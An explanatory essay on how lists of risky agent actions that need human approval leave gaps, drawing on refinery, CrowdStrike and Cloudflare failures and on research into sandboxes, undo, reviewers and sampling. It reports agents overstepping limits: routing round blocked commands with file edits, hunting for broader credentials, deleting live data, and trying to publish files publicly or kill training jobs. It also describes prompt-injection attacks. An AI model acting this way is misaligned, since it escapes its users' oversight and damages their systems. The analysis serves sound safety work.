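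The refinery's hazard reviews were unlikely to correct this because reviewers routinely assumed that equipment in the corrosion inspection programme would not leak from corrosion. They relied on the inspections, and the inspectors relied on the experts' rating. The last review, 38 days before the explosion, did not identify the danger to the exchanger's shell. State officials had audited the unit a year earlier, with the exchanger as a main subject, and found no violation related to it.

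Measuring the real temperature would have helped only partly. The exchanger's hottest section probably ran above the curve at times, and company rules would then have required an inspection. But the section that burst seems to have stayed below the curve, so the curve was wrong. Inspectors can also miss this damage because the cracks may be microscopic. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that using a more resistant steel protects better than inspection.

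In two later accidents, inspectors had checked the pipe that failed, but in the wrong places. On August 6, 2012, a 52-inch section of pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A vapor cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), inspectors had traditionally measured the line at fittings whose steel contained more silicon. Steel with very little silicon, like the section that burst, can corrode up to 16 times as fast. In 2011, inspectors added 12 measuring points on straight pipe, but none on that section.

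Between 2002 and 2011, some of Chevron's own staff made at least six recommendations to inspect the pipe more or upgrade its metal, according to ISHN's *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*. The company's metallurgists had put such pipes in their highest priority group for checking every component. The team that planned maintenance shutdowns turned the requests down because existing measurements, which came from the slow-corroding fittings, showed that the pipe would last through 2016.

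On June 21, 2019, a pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, causing a fire, three explosions and about $750 million in property damage. The line had 141 measuring points, up from 41 in 2002, but none was on the elbow. WHYY's *Chemical Safety Board says PES refinery explosion ‘did not have to happen’* reports that inspectors had checked parts of the line as recently as 2018, but had not checked the elbow for corrosion in 45 years.

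The elbow's steel contained far more nickel and copper than the neighbouring pieces, so it corroded faster and their thickness was a misleading guide to its condition. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022), all the pieces started out 0.322 inches thick, and the refinery's policy was to replace pipe at 0.180 inches. After 46 years, the three neighbouring pieces that investigators tested still averaged 0.287 to 0.307 inches. Even at the fastest of those rates, a piece would have taken about 190 years to reach the replacement limit. The elbow was down to 0.011 inches at its thinnest point. If that point corroded steadily, it passed the limit around 1994. The extra measuring points mostly gave the refinery more evidence about pipe that was in good condition.

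The shop owner could make the same mistakes. The low rating for the 74 test actions is wrong if the test machine holds the live database's password. The owner also gives all 120 code edits the same rating, although one of them may change how the shop calculates refunds. With the invented costs used earlier, the six marked steps account for 86% of the expected harm. If one ordinary edit has an expected loss of $500 instead of 50 cents, the six steps' share falls to 50%.

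### The same damage by another route

CrowdStrike, a security company, sends two kinds of update to the program it runs on customers' computers. New versions of the program go first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that describe new attack techniques went out without these stages, because the company wanted to respond quickly to attackers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that these files are configuration data, not code.

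On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took until about July 29 for roughly 99% of its Windows installations to come back online. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages but didn't do the same for these files, even though a faulty file could do as much damage as a faulty version of the program.

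Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, made the same distinction between software releases and configuration changes. It releases new software first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and it can automatically reverse a release that goes wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), an account of its repair programme, acknowledges that configuration changes skipped this process and spread across the network within seconds.

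The first of two resulting outages came on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine on the network, where it exceeded a limit of 200 entries and caused the software that routes traffic to fail. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later.

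Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, but the query ran every five minutes and its output went everywhere at once, so the change still affected the other system instantly. The gradual introduction also made the fault harder to find. Only some parts of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

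Few people would put switching off an unneeded test tool on a list of dangerous actions, but doing so caused a Cloudflare outage on December 5. The Tech Outlook's *Cloudflare reveals the reason behind its 25-minute outage on 5th December* reports that engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the firewall examine larger requests when they noticed that an internal test tool couldn't handle the new size. Cloudflare explains that they switched the tool off through a system with no gradual release, which triggered a bug. For about 25 minutes, the network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it.

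The shop has a similar gap if its live site reads discount rates from a settings table. The owner's list includes deployments, but the agent could change what customers pay by editing one row of the table, without deploying anything. Agents do find such routes. In Ji and colleagues' test, for example, they used file edits in place of unavailable commands.

An entry such as "anything that changes what customers see or pay" would cover both the deployment and the settings table. But it is harder to apply than an entry that names a command, because a person or program must first work out what each action will affect.

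### A mistake that looks normal at the gate

CrowdStrike's file did pass through one check, a program called the Content Validator. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the validator approved it. The official definition of this type of file had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The validator checked the file against the definition, so it accepted a file that used all 21 fields.

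The mismatch dated from February. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, as did all 12 automated test cases, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require a particular value there. The software tried to read past the end of its data, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike had released the file partly because it trusted the validator and partly because earlier files had worked, but those files could not have revealed the fault.

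A person approving the release would have seen a valid file of a type that had never caused trouble. The shop owner is in the same position when the agent misreads the discount rule and then writes a test based on that misreading.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread the rule. Its own test passes either way, so a pass leaves the chance at 5%. If the owner instead supplies worked examples from real orders, and a misreading would pass them only one time in ten, the chance of a misreading after a pass is

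(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

The examples are useful because they would probably fail if the agent were wrong. Adding approval steps doesn't help if every approver relies on the agent's own test.

The cause of a failure can also predate the task. Chen and colleagues argue that a failure that appears during a task may come from the agent's training, the permissions it received at setup, or later changes to the software around it. At PocketOS, for example, the access token already had permission to delete live data when the agent found it. A list of the agent's actions doesn't cover these earlier decisions.

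### Small steps that add up

On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare cut off some of its customers by repeating a routine operation about 1,100 times (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). These customers use their own blocks of internet addresses with Cloudflare's network, and staff used to remove a block by hand when a customer asked. Cloudflare automated this job with a program that was supposed to fetch only the blocks awaiting deletion. But the program's request left a value blank, so the server returned every block, and the program began deleting them all.

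Code review and initial testing had not caught the error. They had focused on the process a customer would follow, not on a program that deleted blocks by itself. An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about a quarter of the blocks.

Removing one block was ordinary work, and requiring approval for each deletion would have produced a long series of nearly identical requests. A single request to delete all 4,306 blocks would have looked wrong immediately. Some deletions were also harder to reverse than others. Customers could restore many blocks themselves, but engineers had to repair about 300 because those blocks had lost their settings too. The incident lasted just over six hours.

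Cloudflare plans to add a limit that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. The withdrawals averaged 22 a minute, so a limit of 50 an hour would have stopped the program in two or three minutes. But the limit would not catch a program that wrongly deleted three blocks a day, even though that program would remove almost as many in a year.

Errors in documents can build up just as slowly. Suppose an agent updates the shop's catalogue of 2,000 products every week, and each update damages 0.5% of the entries that are still correct. After *n* updates, the share of entries still correct is

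0.995ⁿ.

The first update damages ten entries, which the owner could easily miss among hundreds of legitimate changes. After a year, 23% of the catalogue is wrong, although no update did more damage than the first. The true total could be lower if the agent sometimes corrects its mistakes, or higher if it calculates new prices from wrong ones.

Money is easier to protect because a bank or payment system can keep a running total. A catalogue has no such total, so somebody would have to compare it with an older copy or with the suppliers' prices to see how far it had drifted. Reviewing each week's changes alone would not show this.

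### When reading is the dangerous step

In a prompt injection attack, the decisive step may be reading a web page or an email. Agents read in almost every task, so a list that required human approval for reading would interrupt nearly all their work. Chen and colleagues point out that a user's instructions, ordinary page content and an attacker's text can all reach the agent in the same stream. If the agent treats the attacker's text as an instruction, the attack has already changed the agent's goal before the agent takes any action on the list.

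Asking a person to approve each page wouldn't help much either. The danger is in the page's content, so the approver would have to read every page before the agent did. The page's address doesn't reliably show whether it is safe, because outsiders can add text to many sites that users trust.

A list can still stop an agent from acting on planted text. If the text leads it to pay a stranger, for example, the payment still needs human approval. But an attacker who knows or guesses the list can aim for an action that isn't on it.

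Suppose there are three ways to seriously damage the shop. Two would cost the owner $50,000 each, and the third would cost $40,000. The owner puts gates on the two costlier ones, and each gate stops nine attempts in ten.

| | Average loss per accident, if all three are equally likely | Expected loss per attack, if the attacker chooses the most damaging option |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | $46,700 | $50,000 |
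| Gates on two of the three | $16,700 | $40,000 |

The gates reduce the average damage from an accident by 64%, but the damage from a well-chosen attack by only 20%. A list that works well against accidents can therefore protect much less against attackers.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, and almost none succeeded without auto mode's reviewer. Most of the protection therefore came from how the models treated what they read, not from a list of risky steps. These are the best available results against prompt injection, but a fixed set of attacks can't show how well the models would resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

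### How much do lists improve?

People who favour lists can reply that organisations extend them after each failure, as happened in several of these cases. After the Philadelphia explosion, the API's standard for that type of refinery unit began requiring inspection of every carbon-steel component and weld in zones prone to this corrosion. CrowdStrike now tests each new file and releases it in stages, and customers can choose when to receive it.

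Cloudflare built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them if they cause problems. By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the work that it believes would have prevented the November and December outages. If the bad November file appeared again, machines would reject it and keep using the old one. The company also turned its lessons into rules that automated reviewers apply to all its code.

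No one can fairly expect the list to be complete from the start. WHYY's *Faulty, old pipe caused PES refinery explosion* quotes John Jechura, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines, as saying, "You can't check every square inch of pipe." Jechura added that corrosion is most likely where the flow changes direction. Flow changes direction in an elbow, so even this simple rule would have been a reason to measure the elbow that burst.

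Organisations can be slow to learn, though. Researchers published safe limits for nickel and copper in 2003, but the industry standard didn't require refineries to check every existing component until after the 2019 explosion. WHYY reports "striking similarities" between that accident and Chevron's seven years earlier. Cloudflare was already reviewing its instant configuration system when it spread the December fault. The repair programme itself caused the February outage, when engineers tried to replace a manual process they considered risky.

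Failures also teach people more about common dangers than about rare ones. Suppose an organisation adds each unlisted danger to its list the first time it causes harm. If a danger causes harm once every *T* years on average, the chance that it is still missing from the list after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*T*).

After ten years, a danger that causes harm every year is almost certainly on the list. A danger that causes harm once every 50 years on average has an 82% chance of still being missing, and it may be severe enough to ruin the business.

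An AI developer can learn faster than a single shop by combining reports from its customers. A failure that would happen once in 50 years at one shop would happen about 20 times a year across 1,000 similar shops. But this depends on customers noticing and reporting failures. Combining reports also helps less with dangers that come from one customer's setup, such as a password left on a test machine.

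### What a longer list can fix

The most useful repairs added a broad category to the list, rather than only the item that had just failed. The pipe standard now covers every component in a zone, and Cloudflare's staged release covers most configuration changes. Broad categories can close some of the gaps, but not all.

| How harm gets past the list | Would a longer list help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
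| A known danger has too low a rating | Often | Inspectors can add the missed component, but they also need a method that can detect the damage |
| The same damage arrives by another route | Mostly | One entry can cover many routes if it describes the effect instead of the command |
| An earlier mistake looks normal at the gate | No | The step already has a check, but the approver needs evidence that doesn't share the mistake |
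| Small steps add up | Only if it includes limits on totals | A total works for payments or deletions, but not for errors that nobody counts |
| Planted instructions change the agent's goal | Only partly | Gates can stop some of the harmful actions that follow, but the attacker can choose others |

Even where a longer list helps, it uses up the attention that a short one was meant to save. If the owner adds all 74 test actions because one of them might reach the live database, the number of prompts rises from six to 80. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the owner would probably start approving them without reading. Removing the live password from the test machine would deal with the same danger without adding any prompts.

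## How can the rest of the task be covered?

The shop owner's six gates leave 194 actions that nobody has to approve. In the earlier arithmetic, *r* was the fraction of harm from unmarked steps that other safeguards stop. Some safeguards raise *r* by limiting how much damage any action can do, so they work even if nobody predicted the mistake. Others detect mistakes in the unmarked steps, which can show the owner which steps were missing from the list.

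### Limiting what the agent can reach

A narrow credential, used alongside a sandbox, gives the agent access only to what the job needs. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues for enforcing such limits outside the model, where they don't depend on the agent's judgement. *Agent-Native Applications* gives the example of NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents under a written policy that restricts their access to files, credentials and outside networks.

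Cutting the test machine off from the live database, for example, protects the shop even if the owner doesn't know which of the 74 test actions is dangerous. The PocketOS agent could have done far less damage if the token it found had allowed only changes to web addresses.

The main drawback is setup, because somebody has to work out what access each job needs. If they allow too little, the agent can't finish, and overeager agents often look for other credentials when blocked. A narrow credential therefore protects the shop only if the agent can't find a broader one.

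These limits can't prevent bad work that falls within the agent's permissions. The agent must be able to change order totals to do its job, so it can also change them wrongly. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cordon* that a sandbox protects the computer it runs on but doesn't settle which results should leave the sandbox. The faulty checkout code could be written safely in a sandbox and then do damage on the live site.

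A spending cap, such as the card limits described earlier, limits losses whatever their cause. The owner still has to set the cap high enough for the $800 supplier payment, so $800 could go to the wrong account. Reaching a cap on a cloud account may also shut down a service that customers are using.

Backups limit the loss of data, provided the agent can't delete them too. With hourly backups, the shop would lose at most an hour of orders to a sudden deletion. Gradual damage is harder to repair. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and discovers after 90 days that the agent has been corrupting the catalogue, every remaining copy contains errors. A few much older copies would help, although somebody would have to combine them with the legitimate changes made since.

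Staged release limits how many people a faulty change affects. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a day and sends 5% of customers to the repaired checkout. If the repair overcharges 2% of orders, the chance that at least one of the first *n* orders shows the fault is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

That is 64% after one day (50 orders) and 95% after three days (150 orders). By then about three customers have paid too much, compared with 60 if everyone had used the new page. Somebody still has to notice the wrong charge, and a small shop might wait weeks for 150 orders. Staged release also doesn't work for single actions such as paying the supplier.

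### Letting the agent undo its work

Few agents can reverse their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo effects on the outside world were even rarer.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and working context each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point, writes a note about what went wrong, and restarts from that point.

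In one test of rewind, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The agent ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with working images. An agent without rewind tried to recreate the broken files but couldn't match the originals. With rewind, the agent recovered the originals, kept its earlier repairs and finished the job.

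Across 82 engineering tasks, rewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Rewind has to restore both the files and the context. When Zhuang and colleagues restored only the context, success fell to 43.9%, which is worse than with no rewind. The gain from restoring both was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

These figures measure finished work, not harm prevented. In the main test, the agent was also told after each failed attempt which requirement it had missed, but the shop's agent would get no such message about a misread discount rule. AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, so it can't undo a network request or anything another service has done.

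In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built an undo feature into agents that repair failing cloud services. STRATUS is supposed to allow a change only if there is a way to reverse it. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. The agent runs up to 20 commands as a batch, and the system then calculates a severity score based on alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If the score is higher than it was before the batch, an undo program reverses the whole batch.

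The score may rise temporarily within a batch. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade takes a service offline, which raises the score from 15 to 22. The score then falls to 11, and the system keeps the change. In another, a faulty version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the system restores the previous version.

| How the agent worked | Problems solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 |
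| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent could first clear up the previous failure. The test was small and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current agents might gain less or more. STRATUS also detects only the kinds of harm that its score measures, so it would miss a checkout that runs smoothly but charges the wrong price.

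Cordon, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues, delays outside effects because it can't reverse them. It changes files in a shadow copy and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, including which earlier results went into each message, then releases or discards the changes.

This can catch harm that isn't visible in any single action. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is reasonable, but together they may leak the password. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before release, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14. Chen, Dong and colleagues made their own versions of those defences for the comparison, so the result mainly shows that Cordon works on the kind of problem it was built to solve.

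Delay isn't always possible. The shop's agent could hold the supplier's payment until the end, but it can't test the live page before publishing it. If a task depends on a customer's reply, the agent can't keep the question in an outbox either.

### What undo can't restore

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent restoring it must not need anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If an agent publishes a price of $5 instead of $50, the owner can correct the page in seconds, but can't make customers forget the offer and can't cancel their orders without consequences.

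In one classification of 536 tools that agents can use, 333 are in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read. Of the other 203, 115 (57%) are in the highest class, which includes sending information to outsiders. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, but that figure counts uses of tools rather than the tools themselves, and agents may use the safer tools much more often.

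The classes are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were higher. Some differences depended on whether to count an outsider who might have seen the change. An owner deciding which actions are safe to leave ungated would face the same question.

Undoing an agent's work can also cause damage. Suppose the agent edits a document at noon, a colleague adds a paragraph at one o'clock, and the owner restores the morning's copy at two. This removes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a full copy always lost such later work. Merging the versions kept it when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to choose between overlapping edits. A system that can restore old files therefore needs to check first whether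 anyone has changed them since the agent did.

### Reviewing every action automatically

An automated reviewer can examine all 194 actions, which few people would have the patience to do. It can also detect a known kind of damage when the agent causes it in a way that isn't listed, such as changing prices through a settings table instead of a deployment. Anthropic's reviewer caught 89% of the obviously dangerous commands in its test, but a smaller share when requests were vague.

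Reviewing everything can slow or derail good work. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version without rewind in which a safety model reviewed every action and rejected those it judged unsafe. The reviewer made the agent do markedly worse with GPT-5.4 but made little difference with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The test didn't measure harm, so it shows a possible drawback of review but not the benefit. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. But those customers chose auto mode, and for many the alternative was probably waiting for a person.

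A reviewer also misses harm when it lacks a relevant fact, and tracking what the agent has read can help. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read any data, requires approval for every action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that carried out an attack. The rule would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

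The better rule added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs, but both rules required approval often. The better one would have produced 1,904 prompts for 8,761 actions, or 22%. At that rate, the shop's 200-action job would need about 43 approvals. The better rule caught 11 more attacks, all because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out.

Adding reviewers also helps less if they make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent misreads the discount rule in 5% of jobs, and the reviewer overlooks 10% of these errors at random. Both then fail in 0.5% of jobs. But if the rule is ambiguous and the reviewer usually misreads it the same way, the reviewer might overlook 80% of the errors, and both would fail in 4% of jobs. The reviewer could still score well on tests involving deletions and stolen passwords, so its average error rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

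Using a different model as the reviewer may reduce shared errors, but two models can both misunderstand an unclear sentence. It is more reliable to give the reviewer worked examples from real orders, as suggested earlier. The reviewer also has to notice a problem before it can refer it to a person, so if it and the agent agree on the wrong reading, neither has a reason to ask the owner.

### Checking quiet steps at random

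Baseline sampling means checking a small share of the unmarked steps, whether or not they look suspicious. Pilots similarly check their instruments less often in cruise but never stop. A small sample will miss most of an agent's mistakes, so its main benefit is to test whether the list of high-risk steps is right, just as visits to low-scoring sites tested the warning signs in the TEMPER study.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits for this purpose, alongside audits of suspicious returns. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), the random audits help the IRS estimate unpaid tax and update the models it uses to choose which returns to audit.

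Without fresh samples, those models can become outdated. GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that in 2003 the last detailed study of taxpayers' compliance dated from the late 1980s, and the IRS was reviewing about 47,000 random returns to replace the old data. In a later review, GAO found that some risk scores in one audit selection program had not changed since 2001. An agent's list could become outdated much faster, because the model behind the agent may change several times a year.

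Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut its sample to about 4,000 returns a year. It now draws about 1,500 of them from all returns, with attention to errors that are new or that auditors haven't seen recently, and every return has a chance of selection. It picks the other 2,500 because it expects an audit to change the tax bill substantially. An owner could divide a sample of agent steps in the same way, but the steps chosen for their risk wouldn't show how common faults are in the other steps.

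Suppose the owner checks 300 randomly chosen quiet steps and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

At *p* = 1%, the chance is just under 5%, so the owner can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* checks without a fault give 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

This is weak assurance, because a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly two faults among the 194 unmarked steps in every job. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 steps, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 checks without a fault, which would take the owner about 58 years at ten checks per job and one job a week.

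The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every fault. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of all underreporting by individuals, so it raises its estimate of the tax lost this way from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. If the owner notices only half the faults, 300 clean checks put the fault rate below 2%, not 1%.

The IRS bases its correction on differences between examiners, so the correction can't account for problems they all miss. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems from the usual examiners. The shop could likewise have someone who knows the pricing rules check part of the sample and a programmer check another part.

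Sampling is more useful for common mistakes. If 300 checks found three faults, the estimated rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. If all three involved the settings table, the owner would have good reason to add it to the list. But ten five-minute checks per job would take 50 minutes, longer than the owner spends at the six gates, so the owner may want to sample that heavily only after a change of model.

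### When someone might cheat

Random checks can also deter people from breaking rules. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who might gain by cheating. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) says the inspector aims to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as reliably and quickly as possible.

Suppose the shop owner pays a contractor to read the agent's 120 code edits after each job. The contractor could skip the reading, save $200 worth of time, and report that everything is fine. The owner can spend $20 to check whether the contractor read the edits. A contractor who gets caught loses $1,800 in future work, and a skipped review that goes undetected costs the owner $2,000 on average. The table shows each side's gain or loss compared with the case where the contractor reads the edits and the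 owner doesn't check.

| | Owner checks | Owner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor reads the edits | Contractor $0, owner −$20 | Contractor $0, owner $0 |
| Contractor skips them | Contractor −$1,800, owner −$20 | Contractor +$200, owner −$2,000 |

If the owner checks with probability *q*, the contractor's average gain from skipping the work is

200 × (1 − *q*) − 1,800 × *q* = 200 − 2,000*q*.

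This is negative when *q* is above 10%. In general, if cheating gains *g* when undetected and costs *f* when caught, it doesn't pay as long as

*q* > *g* / (*g* + *f*).

How often the owner must check depends heavily on the penalty. If getting caught cost the contractor only $200, the owner would have to check more than half the jobs to deter cheating. If each check also missed half of the omissions, checking every job would only make cheating break even.

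It also helps if the owner announces the rate, but not which jobs it will cover, and sticks to it. Without a commitment, the owner is tempted to stop checking an honest contractor, who is then tempted to start cheating. They end up with the owner checking 10% of jobs and the contractor skipping 1%, because 1% of $2,000 equals the $20 cost of a check. That costs the owner an average of $20 per job. If the owner instead commits to checking slightly more than 10% of jobs, the contractor has no reason to cheat, and the average cost falls to a little over $2. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this kind of commitment "leadership".

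This reasoning applies to people who choose to cheat, not to honest mistakes. An agent that misreads a discount rule gains nothing from the error, so the prospect of a check won't prevent it. Real records often contain both cheating and mistakes, and the IRS doesn't have enough data to tell deliberate underreporting from confusion. The calculation doesn't help much against an outside attacker either. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually loses nothing when a check stops them, so *f* is close to zero and the required inspection rate is close to 100%.

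### When the agent decides to ask

An agent can also stop and ask for help at steps that aren't on the list. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) analyse when an agent's decision not to ask is safe for the person. At each step of the game, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
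|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's proposed action happens | The agent's proposed action happens |
| Agent asks | The agent's proposed action happens | The person can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

Overman and Bayati deliberately left gates out of their model to study what would make an agent stop voluntarily, so the person can intervene only if the agent asks.

Their main result is that, under two assumptions, if the agent does at least as well by acting as by asking at some step, the person is no worse off. One assumption is that the interaction is a "Markov potential game", in which each side's payoff is a shared part plus a private part that its own choices can't affect. So if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the shared part must have risen.

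The person's payoff includes the same shared part, but its private part could depend on what the agent does. The other assumption, called "ask-burden", is that this private part doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. The person's total payoff therefore can't fall. The assumption wouldn't hold if, for example, the owner valued each question as a chance to learn how the shop's code works.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same payoff, which penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. The main result then follows almost by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove that, if completely safe behaviour is possible, some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight. Neither side can reduce that oversight by changing only its own strategy while keeping the task safe.

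The penalties determine how cautious the agent should be. In one simulation, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for the agent asking and 0.1 for the human overseeing. At a single step, asking is worthwhile if it prevents the unsafe action and the chance of harm is above 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4%.

The guarantee weakens if the two payoffs aren't identical. If they can differ by up to $10, the agent must gain more than $20 to ensure that the person gains too. An agent whose training rewards fast completion might value an uninterrupted job much more than its user does.

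Overman and Bayati tested the idea on simulated tasks with email, payments and other tools. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Even a 3.9% rate would add about eight unnecessary questions to the shop's job, more than the number of gates. A second language model, built from the same base model, played the human and learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky points. When it did so after the agent asked, the simulation guaranteed a safe next step, whereas real people approve many dangerous actions.

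The researchers also had to specify in advance which actions were unsafe. Training could therefore teach an agent to ask about known dangers in new settings, but the theorem does not protect against dangers that the payoff leaves out. An agent that confidently misreads the discount rule has no reason to ask about it.

### Interruptions and near misses

Users can also interrupt the agent themselves. Like monitoring in general, this works best against harm that builds gradually. A running total, such as the number of orders changed so far, would be easier to follow than hundreds of separate commands.

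Stopping halfway can also cause problems. If the owner interrupts the database correction after 20 of 40 orders, half have the new totals and half have the old ones. The agent should therefore make such changes as a unit that either finishes or leaves everything as it was. STRATUS's batches are one way to do this.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of a check or luck. Anthropic describes two from its own offices. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked both, and each suggests a category for a list of high-risk steps.

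Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters. The danger described earlier harms a shop once every 50 years and joins the list only after it has done so, which leaves a 98% chance that it is still missing after one year. If only one occurrence in 100 causes harm, the danger appears about every six months. The chance that it is still missing after a year then falls to e⁻², or 14%, if people report every occurrence, and to 82% if they report only one in ten.

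A reviewer's log of blocked actions is an easy place to start. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of auto mode sessions included at least one block. Many of those blocks may have been false alarms, so somebody has to separate them from the real problems. The log also leaves out everything the reviewer missed. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and it turns out to be empty, only a person is likely to notice and report it.

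Pilots report their own incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and users of agents would need a similarly easy way to report theirs. People are less likely to report an incident if they expect to be blamed for approving the command. A useful report would include what the agent tried to do, what it would have affected, where the mistake began, and what prevented the harm. If the harm was avoided only by luck, the owner should fix the problem as though it had happened.

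The fix could be a narrower credential or a spending cap instead of another gate. Reports can also help shorten the list of gates, but a gate where nobody has refused a request may still be needed, since people may have approved its prompts without reading them.

### Which safeguards cover which hazards

The table matches each safeguard to the ways that harm can get past a list of risky steps.

| Safeguard | Hazards it addresses best | What can still get through |
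|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and narrow credentials | Underrated steps, unlisted routes, planted instructions | Bad work within the agent's permissions |
| Spending caps and limits on totals | Small steps that add up, planted instructions to pay someone | A wrong payment below the cap |
| Backups and undo | Underrated steps, unlisted routes, gradual damage if old copies exist | Leaks, payments and anything outsiders have acted on |
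| Holding outward actions until the end | Harmless-looking steps that combine to cause harm, planted instructions | Actions that can't wait, or that look acceptable at the final check |
| Staged release | Earlier mistakes that look normal at the gate | Rare faults and actions that happen only once |
| Automated review of every action | Underrated steps, unlisted routes, planted instructions | Errors the reviewer shares with the agent, and facts it can't see |
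| Baseline sampling | Underrated steps and common early mistakes | Rare disasters and faults the checker doesn't recognise |
| Random inspection with a penalty | People who deliberately skip their checks | Honest mistakes and attackers with nothing to lose |
| Questions from the agent | Unclear requests that could lead to early mistakes | Errors the agent is confident about |
| Interruption by users | Small steps that add up visibly | Sudden harm and faults nobody notices |
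| Near-miss reports | Underrated steps and unlisted routes in future tasks | Dangers that give no warning or that nobody reports |
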